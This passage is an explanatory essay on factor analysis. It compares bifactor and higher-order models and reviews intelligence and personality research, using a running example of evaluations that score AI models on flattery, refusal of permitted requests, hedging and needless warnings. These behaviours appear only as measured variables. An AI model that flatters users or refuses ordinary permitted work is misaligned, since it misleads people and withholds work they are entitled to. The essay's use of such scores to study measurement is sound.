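Most measures of fit start from chi-square, which grows with the gap between the implied and observed correlations and with the sample size. If a model is correct, chi-square should be close to its degrees of freedom, which here are the number of correlations minus the number of free loadings. For Thurstone's tests, chi-square is 38.2 with 24 degrees of freedom for the higher-order model and 24.2 with 18 for the bifactor model. Two common indices adjust these figures:

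RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the sample size, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which the tests are unrelated. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI measures how much of the baseline model's misfit the fitted model removes, so higher is better, and by convention a value above .95 is good. The higher-order model has an RMSEA of .053 and a CFI of .987, and the bifactor model has an RMSEA of .040 and a CFI of .994. Both fit well, and the bifactor model fits slightly better.

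Another index, BIC, favours the higher-order model on the same data. It adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the sample size for each extra loading, so the bifactor model's six extra loadings add 32 points, while chi-square falls by only 14. A direct test of the proportionality constraints gives a p-value of .03, so an analyst would reject the higher-order model at the 5% level and keep it at the 1% level.

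Rotating the axes leaves all these fit indices unchanged. Asparouhov and Muthén (2026), in *A Unification of Second-Order and Bi-Factor EFA*, show that adding a general factor above correlated axes also leaves them unchanged, as long as the analyst fixes no loadings at zero. Differences in fit between the confirmatory versions therefore come from the zero loadings and proportionality constraints that the analyst imposed.

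Asparouhov and Muthén suggest choosing the model with the simpler loadings instead. They simulated data from a higher-order model with 22 non-zero loadings. A model with uncorrelated axes gave 28 significant loadings on these data, and the higher-order model gave 24. They count this as evidence for a general factor, but a model with correlated axes and no general factor also gave 24. The comparison is therefore a reason to let the axes correlate, but it gives little evidence about why they do.

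### When the wrong model fits better

Suppose the evaluator adds a third flattery test, E, which measures praise for a bad business plan. E correlates at .44 with the other flattery tests, A and B, and at .32 with the refusal tests, C and D. A higher-order model can relate E to refusal only through flattery, so E's correlation with A and B implies a correlation of just .21 with C and D. The model does not fit, because the observed correlation is .32. The bifactor model fits exactly, with E loading .566 on the general factor and .2 on the flattery factor.

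Mansolf and Reise show in *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable* (2017) that this kind of failure distinguishes the two models. The higher-order model implies certain equalities between products of correlations that the bifactor model does not. Here, the correlation of A with B times that of E with C should equal the correlation of A with E times that of B with C, but the products are .22 and .14. Such a check needs three tests of the same kind, so it could not be done with the original four behaviours.

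Even so, the evaluator can't conclude that the general tendency acts on E directly. A higher-order model also reproduces all the correlations if E loads .45 on flattery and .18 on refusal. Perhaps praising a bad plan involves some reluctance to say anything risky, which the refusal tests also measure. An evaluator who compares only the pure versions of the two models will choose the bifactor model whichever explanation is true.

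Murray and Johnson suspected in 2013 that this explained the bifactor model's success in intelligence research. They simulated three data sets of 500 people from a higher-order model based on 21 cognitive tests. The first followed the model exactly. The second had three extra loadings of .2 and six pairs of tests whose residuals correlated at .1, and the third had more such complications. In the first data set, the bifactor and higher-order models had identical CFI and RMSEA. In the other two, the bifactor model fitted better, although a higher-order structure had generated the data.

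Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015), in *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models in Cognitive Ability Research?*, objected that Murray and Johnson had used a single data set per condition, which leaves the role of chance unknown, and had never simulated a true bifactor structure. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each combination of true model, sample size and number of tests, without any complications. The bifactor model did not always fit best. When correlated axes had generated the data, CFI and RMSEA were best for the correlated-axes model in at least 86% of samples of 200 and 99% of samples of 800.

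The higher-order model did much worse. When it was the true model, in samples of 200 with few tests per factor, the bifactor model had the best CFI in 46% of the cases where one model alone came out best, and the higher-order model in only 18%. BIC, by contrast, often favoured the higher-order model when the bifactor model was true. Absolute fit did not help to tell the models apart, since even the wrong models had an average CFI of at least .974 in every condition.

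Real tests usually have complications, so Murray and Johnson's case is probably closer to practice. In simulations of psychiatric symptoms, Greene and colleagues (*Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*) found that the bifactor model fits better than even correlated axes once the data contain minor complications. Molenaar argues in *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model* (2016) that this pattern is to be expected and is not unique to these two models. That seems right, so a better fit shows only that some restriction in the worse-fitting model is false, possibly one unrelated to the general factor.

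As a remedy, Yang and colleagues search for a subset of tests without extra loadings or correlated remainders, and compare the models on that subset alone. In their simulations, this reduced the bifactor model's advantage and made the comparison reliable. But the method requires many tests and, as in the other simulations, many individuals. In Morgan and colleagues' study, estimation failed 405 times, always for the bifactor model and nearly always in samples of 200. Petrova and Burden's table has only 24 individuals, each an AI model.

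AI models also come in families, and Strauss and Preacher warn that data from individuals who belong to groups can appear to have a bifactor structure if the analyst ignores the groups. A few developers with distinctive training methods might therefore be enough to create that appearance.

### Models that fit almost anything

A good fit is informative only if the model could easily have fitted badly. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how easily several models achieve a good fit by fitting each one to 10,000 random tables of correlations among 16 variables. A model's fitting propensity is the proportion of these tables that it fits well.

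A bifactor model met a lenient threshold on 41.7% of the tables with three group factors, 35.0% with four and 29.6% with five. All three versions had 48 free parameters, so the difference can't be due to the number of parameters. A group factor can adjust the correlation between any two variables in its group, so the arrangement of the groups can explain the difference. Sixteen variables form 120 pairs, of which 35 fall within a group when there are three groups and only 18 when there are five.

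Bonifay and Cai had already found something similar in 2017, when they fitted several models for test items to 1,000 random data sets. The bifactor model had a strong tendency to fit any data. A model with a single dimension fitted very few of the data sets, although it had one more parameter than the bifactor model.

Bader and Moshagen reached a different conclusion in 2022. They fitted common factor models to three million random tables and found that the number of parameters explained the differences in flexibility, so that RMSEA allows a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues reply that this study did not compare models with equal numbers of parameters, and that it dropped up to 78% of the tables because estimation failed for at least one model. Bader and Moshagen used only positive correlations, which are typical of mental tests, while Bonifay and colleagues allowed any pattern, including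 many that no set of tests would produce, so their figure of 41.7% is not the chance of a spurious fit in a real study. But the comparison by Bonifay and colleagues shows that correcting for the number of parameters, as RMSEA and CFI do, can miss part of a model's flexibility.

For example, hundreds of studies of mental illness have examined a general factor of psychopathology, called p, mostly with bifactor models. According to Bonifay and colleagues, researchers mistook the repeated good fit for successful replication, even though the loadings varied markedly between studies and some group factors had zero or negative loadings.

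Variants of the bifactor model are also hard to tell apart. An analyst can leave out one group factor and let the rest correlate. Petras found in simulations that this version and the standard one can reproduce each other's results so well that fit indices barely distinguish them. A group factor in one version appears as a correlation between group factors in the other. So whether an analyst finds an additional narrow disposition or a correlation between existing ones may depend on which version they ran.

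### Using a general factor without believing in it

Defenders of bifactor models can answer that they only want to separate broad from narrow variance. A model scores high on the flattery group factor if it flatters more than expected from its general tendency to play safe. This score is useful to a developer deciding whether flattery needs separate attention.

The separation also helps with total scores. If the evaluator adds up the four standardised scores to get a single "playing safe" score, omega hierarchical is the share of its variance that comes from the general factor:

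omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

The variance of the total is 9.28, the sum of all entries in the correlation table. With four general loadings of .566, omega hierarchical is 5.12 / 9.28 = .55. The group factors account for another 31% of the variance, and the remaining 14% is unique to single tests. Cronbach's alpha, the reliability figure that most researchers report, is .76 for the same total and doesn't separate the broad part from the narrow part.

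The evaluator can read omega hierarchical as a prediction, without making any claim about causes. Suppose the evaluator builds a second set of four tests from other cautious behaviours, such as hedging and adding needless warnings. If these tests have the same loadings on the general factor as the first four, but have their own group factors, the total scores of the two sets should correlate at .55. The evaluator can check this whether or not a general tendency exists inside the models.

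But the prediction depends on which general factor the evaluator chose. These four descriptions all reproduce the original correlations exactly:

| Description | General loadings of A and B | General loadings of C and D | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifactor, equal general loadings | .566 | .566 | .55 |
| Higher-order, with flattery loading .9 and refusal .523 | .742 | .431 | .59 |
| Bifactor without a flattery factor | .825 | .388 | .63 |
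| General tendency plus contrast | .707 | .707 | .86 |

In the bifactor model without a flattery factor, the general factor is the flattery axis relabelled. In the last description, the contrast between flattery and refusal cancels out of the total, so everything the tests have in common counts as general. An evaluator could report that the total score is mostly general or only about half general, and cite a perfect fit for either figure. Evaluators can therefore use omega hierarchical without assuming that the factors are real, but they must decide what counts as general, and new kinds of test are a better guide to that decision than fit.

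Ranking individual models on the factors requires more than good fit. With equal general loadings, the four scores determine only 55% of the variance in the general factor and 50% in the flattery factor. By the formula from Johnson's argument, two equally valid versions of the general factor could correlate as low as .10, and two versions of the flattery factor as low as about zero. A developer who expects training against the general factor to reduce all four behaviours needs still more evidence, because that expectation assumes the factor causes them.

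### What fit can rule out

Fit can still show that a model is wrong. A single factor cannot explain the flattery and refusal correlations, because it would require .68 × .68 to equal .32 × .32. Replication Index's *A Tutorial on Hierarchical Factor Analysis* (2022) discusses a real example from Brunner and colleagues, in which a single general factor fitted worse (RMSEA .132) than a model with four narrow factors beneath the general one (.071). A model that let the narrow factors correlate freely fitted better still, so the general factor did not fully account for their correlations.

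A model rejected for poor fit may still be good enough for some purposes. Reise reports that one-factor models routinely fit poorly by CFI and similar indices, even when treating the data as one-dimensional would hardly distort the factor's estimated relations with other variables.

Bifactor models can also fail to fit. About half of the random tables generated by Bonifay and colleagues fitted none of their three versions, even at the lenient threshold. A correlation of .10 between B and D would rule out the bifactor and higher-order models as well as the two pure axes. The evaluator would then know that agreeing with mistaken claims and refusing to write crime stories are related in some way that all three models leave out.

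## What a century of intelligence testing settled and left open

Psychologists have argued about general and narrow factors of intelligence for more than a century, using far larger samples than anyone has of AI models. More data settled some of their questions but left others open, because rival explanations implied the same correlations. To answer those, researchers turned to evidence from brain damage and genetics.

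### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the first general factor in 1904. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested how finely the 24 oldest children could distinguish shades, weights and musical pitches. He compared the results with three rankings of the children, one by their teacher for cleverness at school and two by classmates for common sense. The correlation between a sense test and a ranking averaged .38.

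Spearman reasoned that measurement error had lowered this figure. To correct it, he divided by √(.55 × .25), where .55 was the average correlation among the rankings and .25 the average among the sense tests. The result was about 1. He concluded that whatever the rankings had in common was also what the sense tests had in common, and he called it general intelligence.

The corrected figure could have come out well below 1, so this was a real test. But the sample had only 24 children, so a single correlation of .38 has a standard error of about .18. The corrections could also be drastic. Among 36 younger children at the same school, Spearman's corrections for measurement error and age changed the correlation between pitch discrimination and intelligence from −.25 to +.41.

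He checked his method with an experiment in which a man and a woman shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The correction raised the correlation between their hits from .52 to 1.00, as it should have, because they had aimed at the same bands. This shows that the correction can remove random error, but not that a corrected correlation of 1 always has a single source.

Spearman's best-known table comes from a preparatory school where he had complete results for 33 boys. For pitch and music, he used the 22 who took music lessons.

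| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | .64 | | |
| Pitch | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. If a single factor explained them, then splitting any four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' correlations would give the same product for all three possible splits, as in Johnson's example. For the first four subjects, the products are close, at .53, .52 and .47, but with so few boys a second factor could easily have gone unnoticed.

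When Spearman compared two Latin marks with two French marks, his corrected correlation was only .86, so about a quarter of what the marks in each language shared was specific to that language. He therefore limited his claim to subjects that were at all dissimilar, and attributed their correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which left open whether the cause was one thing or many.

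### Thurstone's seven abilities

Thurstone objected that researchers could make Spearman's check for a general factor succeed by choosing which tests to include. If two tests shared something extra, such as a reliance on fast handwriting, the products of correlations that the check compares would no longer be equal, but a researcher could drop one of the tests and try again. Several sets of tests could each pass this way and then fail when combined. Each set would have its own general factor, and Thurstone asked which one deserved the name g, Spearman's symbol for general intelligence.

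Later research has partly answered this objection. When the same people take several different batteries of tests, the general factors from those batteries correlate very highly, as de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) note in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*. Thurstone's point still applies to narrow batteries, but broad, varied batteries rank people in much the same order whichever tests they contain.

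In 1938, Thurstone published a study in which he gave 56 tests to 240 student volunteers. *Primary Mental Abilities*, a reprinted early review, calls it the first large experimental inquiry with his methods. He extracted 13 factors and rotated them to simple structure while keeping the axes uncorrelated. He interpreted seven of them as primary abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He found no general factor among them and took this as evidence against Spearman.

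Within a year or so, Spearman, Hans Eysenck and a pair of American researchers had each found a general factor, g, in the same data. The Americans also fitted group factors, which agreed closely with Thurstone's descriptions. They could all find a general factor because the tests correlated positively, and Thurstone's rotation had only spread what the tests shared over several axes, as varimax does with flattery and refusal.

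Thurstone later let his axes correlate. In a study of eighth-grade children, he and Thelma Thurstone found that the primary abilities were positively correlated, and that a general factor could account for this. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) also reports a general factor in the scores of 170 first-year engineering students, along with a reasoning factor, a verbal factor and, tentatively, a memory factor. Selection probably narrowed the range of ability among these students, which tends to weaken correlations, so finding a general factor among them is more impressive than finding one in a mixed group.

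The American psychologist John Carroll made this compromise the standard view. For his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, he reanalysed more than 400 datasets and arranged the results in three layers. The lowest layer contains many narrow abilities, the middle layer contains about eight broad ones, such as memory and processing speed, and the top layer contains only g. In 2004, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* described a wide consensus on a hierarchy with g at its top. Some researchers disagreed, including Raymond Cattell and John Horn, whose theory had no g above the broad abilities.

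Carroll's survey is excellent evidence that positive correlations recur and that tests form similar clusters across studies, but it is weaker evidence for a general cause. Carroll let the axes correlate, factored their correlations, and converted the result with Schmid and Leiman's method. If the broad abilities all correlate positively, this procedure will place a general factor above them, whatever made them correlate.

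### Is a general factor a thing?

Cyril Burt, who succeeded Spearman as professor at University College London, argued in *The Factors of the Mind* (1940) that factors are principles of classification. He compared them to lines of latitude and longitude, which help people describe the earth but are not part of it. On this view, Spearman and Thurstone had chosen different ways of sorting the same tests and had no factual dispute about axes. But Burt was inconsistent, because he also described intelligence as an innate general ability, which is a claim about causes.

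In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould charged psychologists with reification, the mistake of treating a mathematical summary as a thing in the head. If a set of tests all correlate positively, their first principal component will weight every test positively, so finding such a component adds little to the correlations themselves. Gould noted that his age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese would all correlate over a decade because all of them were rising. He also argued that g, the general factor of intelligence, could hardly be a real entity if Thurstone could make it vanish by rotating the axes, and he accused Thurstone of reifying his own primary abilities.

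Carroll replied in *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The mismeasure of man (1981)* (1995) that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. Defenders of the method see a factor as a hypothesis about why people differ, which further data can support or refute. Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), a hostile account of the book, reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen accused Gould of attacking positions that no intelligence researcher held. Jensen's accusation is too generous to the field, since Spearman did suggest that g was a kind of mental energy.

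Gould was right that a large first component doesn't establish a general cause. But his argument from rotation fails, because rotating the axes leaves the positive correlations between tests unchanged. The mathematics doesn't guarantee those correlations. Scores on different tests could have been unrelated, or people who were good with words could have tended to be worse with numbers. Instead, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and that needs an explanation whether or not the explanation is a general cause called g.

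### Positive correlations without a general cause

The oldest rival explanation is sampling theory, which the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson first put forward in 1916 with the help of dice. He supposed that the mind contains a huge number of small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests then correlate to the extent that they happen to draw on the same bonds.

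Tredoux (2025) sets out the algebra in *A Gaggle of g's*. Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements of equal importance, and two tests draw on 640 and 360 of them at random. They will share about 230, and their correlation will be 230 / √(640 × 360) = .48. In general, if two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, the expected correlation is

r = √(p₁p₂)

If two further tests use 250 and 160 elements, all six correlations match Johnson's table, which he derived from a single factor with loadings of .8, .6, .5 and .4. The fraction of the 1,000 elements that each test uses is the square of the corresponding loading. Yet only about nine elements contribute to all four tests. Spearman's corrected correlation would also be about 1, although there is no general cause.

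Random draws can't produce two clusters like flattery and refusal, but a more structured version of the theory can. Suppose each of the four behaviours draws on 100 elements. A and B must share 68 of them to correlate at .68, and A and C must share 32 to correlate at .32. The following 200 elements reproduce every correlation in the table:

- 36 contribute only to A and B, and another 36 only to C and D.
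- 16 contribute to A, B and C but not D, and each of the other three sets of three behaviours has its own 16.
- Each behaviour has 16 elements that contribute to nothing else.

No element contributes to all four behaviours, so a general factor has nothing to refer to. A bifactor model with general loadings of .566 would still fit perfectly. An experiment could distinguish this structure from a general factor, because strengthening the 16 elements shared by A, B and C would raise those three behaviours and leave D unchanged.

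Spearman objected that Thomson's theory did not allow for differences between people. Thomson answered that people might differ in how many elements they could use, or in the quality of their elements. This answer comes close to conceding Spearman's general factor, g, because someone with better elements throughout would do better on every test, as would someone with more g.

Tredoux sides with Spearman. He argues that a bond able to contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had assumed what he set out to explain. This criticism applies to the random version of Thomson's theory but not to the 200 elements above, none of which is general. Tredoux also argues that chance alone doesn't produce the correlations, because the theory needs each test to draw on a fixed share of the pool. He is right about this, and Thomson's slogans about the laws of probability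 were too strong.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) updated Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Measuring mental capacity*, which Bartholomew and Deary wrote with another colleague, then showed how to fit the bonds model to data and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, even though the two imply radically different things about the brain. Jensen considered Thomson's theory too vague to refute directly, and Thomson never committed to what a bond was.

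In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps with guessing the meanings of new words. When growth has settled, the level of ability i is

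xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Kᵢ is the level ability i would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it. Even if the K values are independent across people, positive M values make the abilities correlate.

Mutualism can also reproduce the flattery and refusal table if the K values are independent with equal variance, and each behaviour strengthens the other of its kind with an M of .367 and the two of the other kind with an M of .063. Suppose a developer then raises only A's K, until A has gone up by one standard deviation. When the system settles, B will have risen by .38 standard deviations, and C and D by .14 each. If a general tendency explained the correlations instead, and the developer had changed only what is specific to A, the other three would not have changed.

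This argument depends largely on the K values being independent. If good schooling or good health raises all of them, there is a common cause as well as mutual help.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a third account, process overlap theory, in 2016, and credited Thomson as an influence. They think each test requires several mental processes. Some are specific to words or shapes, while others, such as controlling attention, are useful for almost any task. Most tests correlate because they require many of the same general processes. In this theory, g summarises the overlap and causes nothing, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education.

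Thomson's elements add up, so strength in some can compensate for weakness in others. In process overlap theory, the general processes act as bottlenecks. Suppose someone holds the premises of a verbal puzzle in mind 60% of the time and knows the necessary words 90% of the time. If the two are independent, this person solves 54% of the puzzles, and a perfect vocabulary would raise that only to 60%.

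### Evidence from brain damage

If these theories imply the same correlations, one way to compare them is to look at what happens when part of the system is damaged. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (2021), Protzko and Colom argue that fit indices cannot distinguish between the theories, and then review the effects of focal lesions, which are areas of damage confined to one part of the cortex. Such a lesion typically impairs some abilities and spares others, even ones that correlate with the impaired abilities in healthy people.

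This counts against any theory in which losing one ability must impair the others. Protzko and Colom conclude that bifactor models and Thomson's bonds fit the evidence best. Sampling theory easily explains the effects of local damage. In the example with 200 elements, destroying the 36 that serve only A and B would impair flattery without affecting refusal.

The other theories may still be compatible with this evidence. Mutualism describes how abilities develop, and an adult who has learned to reason may no longer need the vocabulary that helped them learn. A higher-order model also allows local deficits, because damage to a narrow ability would not affect the general factor that influences it. If g depends on some property of the whole brain, a small lesion would not remove it.

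Some injuries do have broad effects. Damage to certain highly connected brain regions, for instance, goes with impairment on several kinds of task. In *Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents*, Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues (2020) analysed test scores and brain scans from 402 patients. They found that the general factor coincided with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly. Low scores on the general factor went with damage to white matter, the long fibres that connect brain regions. Predictions from their lesion map correlated at .42 with general ability in 101 new stroke patients, which accounts for about 18% of the variance.

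Process overlap theory would predict the link with working memory, since working memory is a process that many tests require. But someone who believes in a general cause could say that Bowren and colleagues had found where it is. Strokes also follow the blood vessels, and one stroke often damages neighbouring areas, so two abilities may fail together because the tissue they depend on is close.

Lesion studies also depend on the choice of axes. *Cognition Disconnected* starts by observing that maps of supposedly distinct abilities overlap a good deal, perhaps because all of them contain g. Its 2025 version fitted both a correlated-axes model and a bifactor model to patients' scores, with factors including language, processing speed, visuospatial ability and memory. Only the correlated-axes version of the language factor includes g, so the two versions can have different lesion maps. Where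 language appears to be located in the brain therefore depends on a choice of model made before anyone looks at a scan.

### Evidence from genes

Genes offer another test because a person's DNA is fixed before any ability develops, and twin studies were the first to use it. *Intelligence indexes generalist genes for cognitive abilities* reports that diverse abilities have an average correlation of about .30. But their genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic influences on one ability also influence another, exceeded .50 in more than a dozen studies.

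De la Fuente and colleagues estimated the genetic correlations among seven cognitive tests directly from DNA, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each test had between 11,263 and 331,679 participants. For each test, they measured how scores were associated with genetic variants at millions of places in the genome, then compared the patterns across tests. The test scores correlated at .23 on average, while the genetic correlations averaged .53 and ranged from .14 to .87.

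A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in the seven tests. Its share was 95% for a task that involves switching between numbers and letters, but only 9% for reaction time. Leaving out reaction time raised the overall share to 67%, and leaving out all three speeded tests raised it to 70%. The overall share therefore depends on which tests are included.

It is also a share of the genetic variance, which is much smaller than the variance in scores. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* estimates that measured variants explain between 3% and 22% of the variance in twelve cognitive measures, also from UK Biobank. The genetic correlations there average .49, close to the earlier figure, but the two studies have largely the same participants. Generation Scotland, a separate study of 6,950 people, is a better check. De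 la Fuente and colleagues found an average genetic correlation of .52 among its four tests.

They also checked whether each genetic variant's effects on the tests were proportional to the tests' loadings on g, which is close to VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test of a common cause. They found 30 regions of the genome associated with the genetic factor, and 27 of these showed no significant departure from proportionality. Another 21 regions departed from the pattern and were not significantly associated with g. One variant in the gene APOE, a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, had roughly the expected effects on six tests but almost no effect on the verbal and numerical reasoning test, on which scores change little with age in this sample.

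The 27 regions are probably the best evidence described so far for any kind of general cause, but other explanations remain. A test can miss a small departure. A variant might influence many of Thomson's elements at once, or help people stay longer in education, which could improve all their scores. De la Fuente and colleagues say that their findings are not enough to determine what causes the positive correlations, and that genetic effects may enter at one ability and spread to others, as mutualism suggests. Their participants were all of European ancestry and lived in the United Kingdom, and the study used too few tests to separate broad abilities, such as memory, from the peculiarities of single tests.

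*Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, a later analysis of the same seven tests, inferred gene activity from people's DNA. It reports 76 genes whose activity affects all seven tests and 62 that affect individual tests by routes other than g. Both kinds of influence exist, but neither set of genes amounts to an "intelligence gene" that could serve as Spearman's single function.

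### Prediction without an agreed cause

Hardly anyone now disputes that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Hundreds of studies have found that when many people take a varied set of these tests, a general factor accounts for roughly 25% to 50% of the variance, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half of the variance in scores is stable from age 11 to about 80.

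Test scores also predict how people do at school, their later social and economic position, their health and how long they live. They could predict all of this without g being a cause. An employer or a doctor can use the total score to make predictions, as an insurer uses a person's age. But raising the score, for instance by coaching people on the tests, would not necessarily improve their health.

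Narrow abilities can improve on predictions made from g alone. In Generation Scotland, de la Fuente and colleagues predicted people's vocabulary from their DNA, first with a genetic score for g and then with a second score for verbal and numerical reasoning added. The second score increased the variance explained by 62% for vocabulary and by 73% for educational attainment. For a test of processing speed, the matching narrow score added less than 1%. Even if prediction is the only goal, the number of axes worth keeping depends on the outcome being predicted.

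Researchers still dispute whether g is a real cause of test scores or a summary of them. *Evidence that Phenotypic is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) examines the question using four large samples in which genetic and environmental influences can be separated. If g is a real cause, both kinds of influence should pass through it and so affect the tests in the same proportions, whereas if g is a summary, each can affect the tests in its own pattern. The study concludes that g is partly a cause and partly a summary. That would fit the genetic findings, where some variants shift scores on all the tests roughly together and others shift scores on only one or two.

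## Personality questionnaires: how many traits, and at what angle

Personality research resembles the study of AI behaviour more closely than intelligence research does. Personality questions have no right answers, and personality traits don't all correlate positively. Psychologists have therefore had to argue about how many axes there are as well as where to draw them.

### From words to factors

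Spearman could start from school subjects, but nobody had a list of personality traits to test, so psychologists took theirs from the dictionary. According to the lexical hypothesis, people invent words for the differences between people that matter to them, and the most important differences usually get a single word. If that is right, a dictionary contains a fairly complete list of traits. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert found almost 18,000 English words for describing people, of which about 4,500 seemed to name stable traits. Lists of AI behaviours have a similar origin, since "sycophancy" and "refusal" name behaviours that bothered users and developers.

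Researchers then shorten the list, ask people to rate themselves or someone they know on each word, and run a factor analysis on the correlations between the ratings. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few factors can summarise many words because anxious people tend to be depressed and fearful, and organised people tend to be hardworking. Yet the best-known attempts to find the basic traits ended with different numbers of them (16, three, five and six).

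Raymond Cattell arrived at 16 factors. In the 1940s he reduced the 4,500 words to 35 groups, partly by his own judgement, because factoring a larger table by hand was impractical. His decisive choice was to keep many narrow factors and let them correlate. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* cites five later attempts to replicate his work with other methods, which arrived at five factors.

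Hans Eysenck started from psychiatric symptoms instead of words from the dictionary. In 1944 he published a factor analysis of 700 soldiers with neuroses, and he came to describe personality with two broad axes, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). He later added psychoticism, which is roughly coldness and aggression. His choice of patients made neuroticism likely to be prominent, but his dispute with Cattell was mostly about how broad a trait should be. Cattell's 16 factors correlate with one another, and factoring those correlations gives a few broader factors, two of which resemble Eysenck's extraversion and neuroticism.

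In 1963 Warren Norman was likely to find five factors, mainly because of the items he chose. He used 20 rating scales, four for each of five factors that two US Air Force researchers had already reported. Lewis Goldberg addressed this problem in 1990 by starting from 1,431 adjectives, which he grouped into 75 clusters. He found nearly the same five factors with several methods of extraction and rotation, although the rotations he compared were all designed to produce simple structure. These factors are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience.

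Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee proposed the HEXACO system in 2004, drawing on studies of trait words in several European and Asian languages. It adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and modest to sly and greedy. Some accounts of sycophancy in language models now use this system. Ashton and Lee also rotated two of the Big Five axes. The Big Five treat anger as a mixture of high neuroticism and low agreeableness, whereas HEXACO treats it as low agreeableness alone. Sentimentality moves from agreeableness to emotionality, the HEXACO counterpart of neuroticism. An irritable person who rarely worries could therefore score above average on neuroticism and below average on emotionality.

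### What recurs in other languages

If the differences between these systems came only from analysts' choices, one would still expect some factors to recur wherever people describe one another. Researchers measure recurrence by congruence, the cosine between two columns of loadings. If a word has loading a in one study and b in the other, then

congruence = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The value is 1 when the columns are proportional. By a common convention, factors count as the same at .95 or more and as fairly similar between .85 and .94. This standard is lenient when all the loadings are positive. In the flattery and refusal example, one uncorrelated axis has loadings of .8, .8, .2 and .2, and the general tendency has .707 on all four behaviours. Their congruence is .86, although the first is a tendency to flatter and the second is a tendency to play safe in every way.

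Before calculating congruence, researchers often rotate one study's axes to match the other's as closely as possible, a step called Procrustes rotation. The general tendency and the contrast would then have congruences of 1 with the two uncorrelated axes. High congruence after rotation therefore shows that two studies found the same space, but not that they agree on where the axes go. Low congruence is more informative, because it shows a disagreement that rotation could not remove.

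*Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages* (De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, 2010) used this method on 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages. It extracted solutions with one to six factors from each set and compared them across every pair of sets. On average, the solutions with three factors replicated, and those with more did not. The three factors are roughly extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, which leaves neuroticism and openness without factors of their own.

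Each comparison could use only the words that two sets had in common, so a factor might fail to recur because its words had no translation. *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure*, by De Raad, Barelds and colleagues, later merged 11 sets into one table of 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms, so its analysis relies less on comparing pairs of sets. *The Substantive Nature Of Psycholexical Personality Factors* (2002) compares the meanings of the words in six European studies rather than relying on coefficients, and also supports conscientiousness as a general factor.

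Three is not a natural limit, however. Saucier reviewed studies of trait words in 16 languages and found that structures with one or two factors replicate most easily, while those with more factors are likely to predict better. A researcher who wants axes that hold everywhere will therefore keep fewer factors than a researcher who wants to predict behaviour in a single country.

The Big Five get more support when researchers translate an existing questionnaire. *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, by Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, notes that such tests have supported the model in more than 50 societies. It also reports that translated questionnaires in Italy yielded a neuroticism factor that studies of Italian trait words did not. A translated questionnaire contains items chosen to measure five traits, so it can show that the five clusters hold together elsewhere, but not that people there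 would have arrived at the same five.

Even this kind of replication can be uneven. In a large international study, the average reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of the five scales was .62 in Morocco, .59 in Tanzania and .48 in both Ethiopia and Congo, below the usual standard of .70. The factors in the African samples still had high congruence with the American factors. But participants in six of the seven African countries took the test in English, and four of the samples contained only college students.

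Gurven's team gave a translated 44-item questionnaire to 632 Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Only about a quarter of Tsimane adults can read. Their language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", so the translators used descriptive phrases. The five scales had poor internal consistency, and neither the factor analysis nor a Procrustes rotation towards American results strongly supported the Big Five. The team instead found two main factors, which they interpret as prosociality and industriousness.

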